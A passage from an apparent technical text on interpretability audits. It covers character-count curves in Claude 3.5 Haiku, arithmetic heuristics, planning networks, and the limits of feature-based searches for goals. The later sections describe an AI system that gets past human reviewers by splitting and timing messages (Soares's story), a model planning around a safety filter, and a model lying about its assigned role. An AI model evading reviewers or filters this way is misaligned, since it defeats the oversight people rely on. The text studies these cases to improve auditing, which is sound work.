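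Code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model must infer the limit from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and check whether the next word fits. It receives only a sequence of token numbers, with no spelling or layout.

In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters. The last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The word "aluminum" needs nine more, including the space, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the text describes element 50 instead, "tin" fits and Haiku writes it. Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

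### Ten features along one curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still work on such a curve, just as you can work out how far you have climbed a spiral staircase from your height alone. A probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, and an auditor who saw only that result could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model stores the count along one direction.

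In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten features track the count. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active, and the activations rebuilt from all ten follow the curve closely. An auditor would have to read the ten features together to recover the count. Dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the ranges are not arbitrary, although some features also split by line width.

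Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. When they removed its main dimensions at one early layer, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also changed the count that the model had stored for the aluminum example, by replacing the average activation $\mu_{42}$ for 42 characters with the average for some other count $c$:

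$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers, keeping the two counts consistent. Editing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

### How several heads build the curve

The attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the neuron blocks do, so Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on the heads. They describe a simple way in which one head could count. Suppose it gives each token since the last line break a small attention weight $\alpha$ and gives the rest to the line break itself, which contributes nothing. If token $j$ has $c_j$ characters and contributes $c_j\mathbf{v}$, the head's output is

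$$\sum_j \alpha\, c_j \mathbf{v} = \alpha\, C\, \mathbf{v},$$

where $C$ is the number of characters so far. This works for lines of up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, but the output only grows longer along one direction. To keep 150 counts apart on a single line, the model would need either very long vectors or gaps so small that noise would hide them. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer, which removes much of the difference in length.

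The heads in Haiku's first layer make rough estimates that cover different parts of the line. One head attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, it adds evidence for a count of 5 to 20 characters and against 30 to 80. Afterwards, it adds evidence for about 40 characters, roughly the length of eight average tokens, and adjusts this estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads work similarly but switch at different distances from the line break.

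On average, each of these heads moves the activation along an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds their outputs. For example, if one head's output grows along $\mathbf{v}_1$ for the first 20 characters and another's grows along $\mathbf{v}_2$ for the next 20, their sum moves along $\mathbf{v}_1$ and then turns towards $\mathbf{v}_2$, and more heads add more turns.

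Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single head could not produce the whole curve. A head's output is a weighted combination of its inputs, so the curvature of those inputs limits the curvature of its output. Heads in the next layer sharpen the curve that the first layer built. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Classifiers trained on the stream after layer 1 still have a typical error of five characters.

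### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of the previous line on a second curve, at the line-break token. An attention head can compare this width with the character count because it attends more to tokens whose key vectors have a large inner product with its query vector. It computes the query from the current token and a key from each earlier token.

In the residual stream, the directions for character counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. An attention head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head has weights that rotate these directions so that the similarity rises to nearly 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the current line is about to end.

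A simplified version with circles shows why this needs a curve. Put a count of $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and a width of $k$ at angle $\omega k$, and let the head rotate the count by $\omega s$. The inner product is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-s)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $s$ characters remain, whatever the width, provided that all the numbers fit within one turn. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, the product would be proportional to $i\,k$. It would grow with the count and the width and would have no peak near the end of the line.

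A single boundary head can't tell all the relevant distances apart. One head in Haiku, for example, has similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two other heads in the same layer rotate the curves by different amounts, and the three outputs together distinguish all the relevant distances. Their sum lies on a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. After finding the first of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there must be others.

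About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors come from wrong guesses about the next word.

The account also led to a way to disrupt the count. In listings of code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark where the count should restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

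### What found the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, but they made little progress. They probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also hadn't expected the width to be stored only at the line break, and they used probes with a one-dimensional output. They made their breakthrough with a crosscoder and an attribution graph.

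An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer, so if a concept persists through ten layers, ten SAEs may each learn their own version of it. A crosscoder gives several layers a shared list of feature activations $f_i$ and gives each feature a separate direction in every layer:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_\ell = \mathbf{d}_0^{\ell} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell} .$$

A crosscoder is trained like an SAE, except that the reconstruction error covers all the layers together. (Wu and Che's crosscoder has the same design but uses two models instead of several layers.) An auditor can see that features in different layers belong together. But the crosscoder does not show which heads or neurons produced a feature, and it omits whatever the reconstruction misses.

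A cross-layer transcoder imitates a computation instead of rebuilding its result. As Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* explains, it reads the input to the neuron block at each layer and predicts the outputs of that block and all later ones. If $f_i^k$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $k$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is, apart from a constant,

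$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell}\sum_i f_i^k\,\mathbf{d}_i^{k\to\ell} .$$

Researchers can replace all the neuron blocks with the transcoder's predictions, keeping the original attention heads, to obtain a replacement model whose steps are easier to read. A local replacement model also adds back the transcoder's errors on the prompt under study. It then matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but the errors remain unexplained.

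An attribution graph traces one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. Each edge records how much one node contributes to another, and the researcher removes the edges and nodes that matter least. An error node can strongly influence the output, but it has no label. The basic graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token.

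The central step in line breaking happens in the attention scores, where the boundary heads make their comparison. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also split these scores into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contributions came from a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and one for a current count of 35 to 50. They noticed that several such features were often active at once, with different strengths, which led them to look for a curve.

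The researchers saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. They understood the differences only after measuring each feature on text with known character counts and line widths. An auditor who labelled the features in the usual way would probably have labelled them all "line breaks" and not investigated further.

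Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders on another task where researchers already knew part of the mechanism. GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress years below it. Goodfire's transcoder, with 589,824 features, also found features for large and increasing numbers, but their roles differed from those of the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted years above about 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The transcoder's token accuracy was 59%, so it gives a far from complete account of the model, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the transcoder.

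### The count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on open-weight models. On 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters, GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m and 77.9% for Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more here than model size.

Linear probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in GPT-2. The best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 18 and was never one of the first two, unlike in Haiku. In the stronger models, three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variance between the averages, which lay along a helix. One turn of the helix took about 155 characters in three of these models, close to the line width of 150, so the choice of line width may partly determine the shape.

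T-Tech then looked for the count in public SAEs. It ranked features by how much their average activation varied along the line, rather than searching by label. The 20 highest-ranked features peaked at positions from the start of the line to the end, and in Llama and Gemma-2 their directions together contained most of the curve. The automatic labels often sounded plausible but did not describe what the features did. T-Tech found the features because it knew what quantity to look for and could calculate it for every token.

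In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B uses the curve. Their probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.86 at layer 5, and three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of the variance between the averages. Removing those dimensions sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

Todd and colleagues also tried to improve the model's line breaks by changing the curve. On lines of up to 300 characters, the original model's breaks missed the limit by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary training on the task reduced this error to 4.6. Training only the layer-5 activations to lie on a cleaner helix, without any reward for correct line breaks, reduced it to 7.3. But when they copied the improved positions on the helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9.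 Copying other low-dimensional parts of the activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement.

The helix matters to the task, but most of the model's improvement from training comes from something else. An auditor who compared the models only on structure the auditor already understood would notice the cleaner helix and could mistake it for the cause of the improvement.

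### Sums inside the model and sums at the output

Although many heads build the character count, an SAE at a later layer can detect it, because the heads add their contributions to the residual stream and the boundary heads take the finished count as input. Any combined quantity that a later component depends on has to reach that component in some form, so an auditor who examines the right layer has a chance of finding it.

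Contributions can also add up without any component reading their total. A model's last step gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the odds between two tokens are the exponential of the difference between their logits. Suppose 20 components each add 0.15 to the logit of answer A relative to answer B. Together they add 3, which multiplies the odds of A by

$$e^{20\times 0.15} = e^{3} \approx 20 .$$

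If A's probability would be 5% without them, it is about 50% with them. Removing one component multiplies the odds of A by $e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86$, which lowers its probability only from 50% to 46%.

An auditor who removes components one at a time would probably rank each of them as unimportant. If the auditor can judge the behaviour only by sampling and grading whole answers, reliably detecting the effect of one component would take about 2,800 answers with it and 2,800 without it, by the standard used earlier for weak features. Removing components in groups would reveal the larger effect, but just 20 components form more than a million possible groups.

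The auditor could do better by measuring how much each component's output raises A relative to B and adding up the results, which sum to 3 apart from complications caused by rescaling. But this requires the auditor to know which two answers to compare, and no single pair would reveal a tendency that affects thousands of decisions in different words. An SAE on the final layer might have a correctly labelled feature for "about to answer A", but that feature would not explain why the model prefers A.

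### Self-repair

Removing a component can also trigger self-repair, in which later parts of the model change what they do and partly restore the original output. Self-repair happens within a single run, without any training, whereas the models in *BLOCK-EM* developed new routes to misalignment as they were trained further.

A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while negative name-mover heads make it less likely. If an experimenter removes a name-mover head, the negative heads suppress the name less. "Interpretability in the Wild", the 2022 paper that mapped the circuit, also reports backup heads that start copying the name when the usual heads are missing. Rescaling can further offset the removal, because taking out one contribution may shorten the activation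 vector and give the others more relative weight.

If later components restored 70% of the lost contribution in the example above, removing one of the 20 components would lower the logit by only 0.045. The odds would then fall by about 4% instead of 14%. To measure the direct effect, an auditor can hold the later components at their original outputs during the ablation. A large gap between this effect and that of an ordinary ablation is a sign of self-repair. The auditor can also remove the component and its suspected backups together, but has to identify the backups first.

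### Splitting the weights

SAEs, crosscoders and transcoders describe a model through its activations, while parameter decomposition splits up its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model processes its input. Parameter decomposition does not assume that a computation belongs to one neuron or one attention head, so it could in principle treat several heads working together as one mechanism.

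Two versions of the method appeared in 2025, and researchers applied them mostly to toy models, though one study covered a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

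$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ in its input and writes along one direction $\mathbf{u}_c$ in its output. For every token, a separate network estimates how much each subcomponent matters, from 0 to 1. Training keeps these estimates low while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are weakened or removed.

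The output must stay nearly the same no matter which combination of the unimportant subcomponents the method removes, not only when it removes them all. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of two parts that cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as important. The rule also covers backups. If either of two parts can do the same job, removing one has no effect but removing both does, so the method cannot treat both as unimportant. It also could not treat all 20 components in the logit example as unimportant, because removing them together would change the odds twentyfold.

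Nobody can test every combination of removals, so training uses random removals and removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. The resulting decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are ever important and an average of 205 are important at a given token. In the attention layers, subcomponents with a specific role typically span several heads. A head-by-head analysis of the character count would split up this kind of structure, but the paper's detailed circuit studies cover gendered pronouns and closing brackets rather than the character count.

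The decomposition is still rough. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the important subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its original training. A more thorough search for damaging removals broke the model completely by removing subcomponents that were supposed to be unimportant. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way to reach the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective.

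Scaling up has meant dropping some of these requirements. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. In a joint decomposition of two prompts, one for the Python library numpy and one for pandas, 69 of the 77 subcomponents closely matched ones from separate decompositions. This result is encouraging for an auditor who has already found inputs on which a model misbehaves, but the method offers less help in finding those inputs.

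Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed the weights of larger models by tying each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the activations and training the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model then had to identify which of five texts did not activate a given piece. It succeeded 62% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Qwen, but with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method its success rate was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

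In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues recovered parts of the circuit that completes sentences with "Mary". Removing one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating "John". However, their method drops the requirement about combinations of removals, after that requirement gave mixed or negative results in tests. The method also learns its pieces together with a sparse list of activation features, which brings back some of the assumptions of an SAE. The pieces may be easier to interpret, but there is less reason to trust the method with computations made up of many weak or redundant parts.

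### A count and a goal

Gurnee and colleagues could check each step of their account because a short program can calculate the correct character count for any token. This let them average activations for each of 150 known counts, measure how each feature responded, and replace one count with another.

An auditor who suspects that a model favours users' approval over accuracy has no such program. They would have to decide what makes the value higher or lower, whether one scale covers both medical advice and praise for a bad poem, and which texts should change it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the geometric approach becomes difficult with concepts that are hard to parametrise. Even for line breaks, a simple case, their first probes targeted the wrong quantities. They knew to keep looking because the model was breaking lines in the right places. If an auditor described a goal badly and then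 failed to find it with a probe, they could easily conclude that the model had no such goal.

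## Competence and goals produced by many heuristics

Many parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute to its character count, but later layers use the finished total. A goal produced by many heuristics might have no equivalent of that total, in which case the last of the four assumptions behind a feature-based audit would fail. Researchers have studied such arrangements mostly in arithmetic and board games, where they can check every answer, so there is far more evidence about how heuristics produce abilities than about how they produce goals.

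### Arithmetic from narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, rather than by using a general method or recalling answers from training text. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000.

The researchers first copied activations, one component at a time, from a run on one arithmetic problem, such as "21 + 17 =", into a run on another, such as "226 – 68 =". The components that changed the answer most formed a simple circuit. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the neuron blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer there. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance,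 measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

Nikankin and colleagues then measured how strongly each of these neurons fires for every pair of numbers. One neuron fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, digit patterns or two equal numbers. The researchers listed such rules and counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule fitted at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator followed at least one rule.

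That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because the list includes many overlapping ranges and the remainders for 11 different divisors, which gives a neuron many chances to match at least one rule. The ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applies, and by less on other sums. The researchers also removed neurons chosen separately for each sum, using the rules that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

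They also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier, more general method during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of rules built up gradually. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they tested, so they found no sign of another method.

### One sum worked through

Nikankin and colleagues matched four example neurons to rules, and the sum 42 + 222 = 264 fits those rules. A neuron in layer 16 fires when the first number is small. One in layer 17 fires for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as 42 and 222 both do. Such neurons depend on only one of the two numbers being added, so they cannot favour the right answer directly, but later layers can use their output. In the last layer, one neuron fires when the sum is roughly between 240 and 270, and another fires when it ends in 64, so 264 is the only sum that activates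 both.

Real neurons follow their rules only approximately, so the model needs many of them. As a simplified example, suppose that four rules each add 5 to the logits of the numbers they fit:

| Rule | Numbers it favours |
|---|---|
| Size of the sum | 240 to 270 |
| Tens digit | numbers with a 6 in the tens place |
| Remainder after division by 5 | numbers with remainder 4 |
| Parity | even numbers |

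Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 264 fits all four rules, and it gets a probability of about 90%. Another 16 numbers fit three rules. Without the parity rule, 264 and 269 tie at about 45% each. Without the size rule, all ten numbers that end in 64 tie at about 9% each. The actual model is less affected by losing one rule, because several unrelated types of rule support each answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the sums Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer a little less total support. An auditor who counted the relevant features would therefore have learned little about whether the model would get a sum right.

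### Rules that share a variable

A rival account appeared a few months later. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a generalised helix, a combination of a straight line and several circles:

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

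The main periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's angle on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its angle on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is even. The models could add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, a method called the Clock algorithm because it resembles moving the hand of a clock.

In GPT-J, replacing the activation at the first number with its fitted helix restored 7.2 logits, compared with 8.3 for the full activation. The middle layers appear to build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the angles, and they allow that the Clock algorithm might be one of several methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists further evidence for general methods, including attention heads in other models that pass on carries.

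The two accounts are similar, because an angle on a circle with period 5 carries the same information as a set of neurons for each remainder after division by 5. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. To answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it stores months on a circle and could in principle move six places around it.

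To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied a small part of the activation from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When they copied from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. The model therefore has an internal variable for the sum and uses it for ordinary addition, months, weekdays and hours.

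Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. Individually, the 28 neurons resemble heuristics. For questions about time, for instance, one neuron combines a signal for starting hours that are multiples of five with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. But neurons with the same period together produce a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 narrow the answer to 2, 22, 42, 62 or 82, and neurons with longer periods are needed to identify the correct one. Removing only the two parity neurons shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

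So a network can have a shared variable even when an auditor has a complete and correct list of its narrow rules. An auditor who labelled the 28 neurons one by one could describe each accurately and miss that together they compute a sum. The network can also have the variable when its answers are wrong. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the same method recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to convert the result into a month.

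Some of the same neurons are also used when a problem is written in a different format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems, and ranked the important neurons for each format. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined when they included more, which suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons and that the rest are specific to each format. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Many of the rules therefore apply across formats, even though each covers only some numbers.

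### Local rules in a model that plays Othello

In Othello, placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. OthelloGPT, a small GPT, learned to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, and linear probes can read the board state from its activations. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how the model computes the board state and predicts moves.

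The model appears to update its internal representation of the board with many rules that each cover a small area. For example, one neuron follows this rule: if the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. An earlier neuron switches this neuron off if B4 is empty. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so the model needs separate neurons for other squares. The rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error.

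The model chooses legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 board patterns that make some move legal, and for 75% of them the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects groups of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average. Removing them in the final layer raised it by about 15%, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suggest that this helps the model spread its predictions evenly over all legal moves.

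The researchers could not rule out that OthelloGPT also has a compact algorithm. A commenter on the study points out that using many fast, approximate rules may be close to the best a transformer can do in a few layers. People and ordinary programs can update the finished board from the previous move, but a transformer finishes its board in a late layer, and the early layers at the next position cannot read that layer's output. It therefore has to reconstruct much of the game at every move.

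OthelloGPT thus combines an internal representation of the board with rules that have no general form. The rules both write to this representation and read from it, so one rule can correct another's errors without a direct connection between them.

### Networks that plan ahead

Some networks do compute the consequences of their moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally runs its network many times while it searches through possible continuations. The study examined the network's internal computation during a single run to see whether the network itself looks ahead.

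Researchers found that Leela's chess network represents strong future moves for both sides, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them. The network is a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could disturb the activation at one square at a time. Squares involved in later moves were unusually important. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single clear line of play.

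In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. The agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the game, but linear probes could read from its activations, for each square, the direction in which it would later move and push boxes. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

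Both results are evidence against the view that trained networks contain only heuristics. But the tasks may favour planning. In chess and Sokoban, a move that looks good locally can lose the game several steps later, so a network gains a lot from predicting consequences. Adding two numbers below 300 doesn't require such predictions. Look-ahead is also compatible with heuristics, which a planner needs to decide which moves to consider.

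The probes in both studies detected plans for where pieces or boxes would go. An auditor can find such a plan even if no feature represents the objective behind it. The researchers knew how to describe a plan because they knew the rules of the games. Deciding what to probe for would be much harder in a language model that works on open-ended tasks.

### A maze network pulled towards two targets

A maze-solving network that Alexander Turner and colleagues analysed in 2023 lies between these cases. Other researchers had trained it to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When they later placed the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

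Turner and colleagues found that the network steers the mouse towards several targets, and that the situation affects which one prevails. Eleven channels in the middle of the network track the position of the cheese. By changing activations in these channels by hand, they could often draw the mouse towards a chosen place, though their control was only partial. They describe the representation of the target as redundant and distributed. The mouse's behaviour reflects the balance between the pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner, so no part of the network had to hold the complete objective "go to the cheese, unless the corner attracts you more".

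Turner and Quintin Pope had proposed in 2022 that many learned values have this form. Their shard theory holds that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and that these computations become active in situations like those in which they formed. A shard is one such influence on decisions. An agent with several shards can look consistent until they favour different actions. The maze network fits this theory well, but it is small and was trained with simple rewards, so it offers little support for shard theory as an account of language models.

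The network shows how looking for a single goal can mislead an audit. A probe for the position of the cheese would find a real signal that influences behaviour, and the auditor might conclude that the mouse wants cheese, but that conclusion would hold only in some mazes.

### Deception from ordinary skills

The examples so far concern how a network encodes its abilities or goals. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described another way that harmful behaviour could be missed by examining a system's parts, which he called deep deceptiveness. A system with general problem-solving skills might deceive people because deception works, even though none of the skills it combines looks deceptive.

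He illustrates this with a story about an AI system that is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond shell. The system sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to deceive them, and it has learned internal mechanisms that cut off reasoning when it starts to lead towards deception.

The system is about to send a message containing its longest set of instructions yet. It checks the plan for flaws by simplifying it and comparing it with past experience, which has worked well recently. Longer messages have led to disproportionately longer delays, so the system extrapolates that this one has more than a 1% chance of blocking the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually occur because people review long messages before approving them. The system doesn't consider this explanation, since reasoning about the reviewers could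 be a first step towards deceiving them. It also has no record of messages that people rejected, so it has no evidence that a rejection would be harmless.

The system therefore treats the delays as a technical obstacle. It works out that they depend on how long and how novel a message is, and that they correlate with the kinds of questions the operators ask that day. At this point its learned mechanisms cut the reasoning off. A separate process for stalled work then applies a general technique, translating the problem into an abstract graph and searching it for a solution. The graph includes the operators and how carefully each tends to check messages. The solution is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen smaller requests first. The learned mechanisms don't cut this reasoning off because they have never had to deal with such graphs. When the system translates the solution back, it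 finds that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start, and it begins to investigate why it couldn't reach the solution directly.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to work differently. He argues that every technique in it has legitimate uses. The same graph search helps with strategy games and network routing, so developers cannot train it away without making the system much less capable. Getting past the reviewers would serve the system's immediate aims, and a system that is good at finding useful facts may discover this one by a route nobody anticipated. He thinks developers could either build a system whose aims deception would not actually serve, or make sure the system never combines its skills in this way. The second option, he thinks, requires a deep understanding of how the system reasons.

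Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center objected that most people who hope to train honest systems would train them to report their internal reasoning faithfully, rather than just penalise deception. Soares replied that, as the system became more capable, such training would run into a similar problem. Xu also asked why the system would find such an elaborate workaround before a mundane one, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

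The system in the story has an objective, not just a collection of heuristics. It tries to get experiments done quickly and searches for plans that achieve this, which makes it more like the Sokoban agent than like a model doing sums. An auditor could find the objective, label it correctly and approve of it. The danger is in what the system would do to achieve this harmless goal, which a search for misaligned goals does not address.

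How often this would leave no suspicious features is an empirical question. The closest real case is evidence against Soares's view, because features for evasion and secrecy fired when Claude Mythos Preview planned a way around a safety filter. But as far as the case shows, that model had no training that suppressed those features, and one case is weak evidence about systems that solve problems in less familiar ways.

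### Two levels of description

In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith raise a more basic difficulty. They argue that to detect deception from a model's mechanisms, an auditor needs to know how intentional descriptions of the model relate to algorithmic ones. An intentional description explains a system's behavior by its beliefs and desires. For example, a strategically deceptive system believes that someone is watching, wants to avoid being caught, and acts accordingly. Interpretability research mostly gives algorithmic descriptions, which concern features, circuits and the steps of a computation.

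The simplest possibility is that one variable in the network corresponds to one intentional state. Refusal comes close to this, since researchers have found a direction that reliably makes models refuse requests. A state might instead consist of several simpler states, each with its own variable, or a network might represent the same belief in several overlapping ways.

Angelou and Smith consider a more difficult possibility, that the state exists only in how the whole is organised. They use an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these places are organised, so seeing another building would not help the visitor find it. If deception is like this, searching for a deception feature is a category mistake.

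The comparison with a university does not establish whether deception has the same structure. A commenter objected that even a state without a simple description has some implementation, and that narrowing it down to half of the network would be progress. Smith answered that he and Angelou were defending only the possibility of such states, and that some intentional states may well correspond to single variables. Their stronger practical point still holds, which is that finding a direction for refusal does not show that every state relevant to safety has one.

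To make progress, they suggest dividing strategic deception into abilities that researchers can study separately:

- modelling the world, including what other people believe
- modelling itself and its situation
- modelling the user
- pursuing goals over long periods
- reasoning without revealing it

These abilities occur in ordinary use, so researchers could collect examples of them without waiting for a model to scheme. But honest work also requires some of them, since a good tutor models what a student believes and an assistant with a long task needs a long-term goal. Detecting all five in a model would therefore show only that it could deceive. To tell whether it was deceiving, an auditor would have to know how its actions depend on what it expects other people to think.

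### Lies about facts the model represents

The same commenter proposed a lie detector that avoids most of this problem. A model may represent simple facts clearly, for example that Paris is the capital of France. An auditor who can read such beliefs can also notice when the model asserts the opposite. Strategic deception usually involves lying, so the detector might catch it without the auditor having to understand how the model strategizes.

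The proposal fits *The Secret Agenda* well, because the model's claim to be a Liberal contradicted the role in its prompt. A detector that compared the claim with the prompt might have detected the lie that the labelled features missed.

Smith doubted that the method would extend to all beliefs. "This safeguard is adequate" is a judgement about a particular situation, and the model may not store it the way it stores a country's capital. The detector must also identify which belief a statement contradicts, either from a list prepared in advance or while the model generates text. A model could also generate whatever the listener wants to hear without representing whether it is true. It would then mislead people without outputting anything it represents as false.

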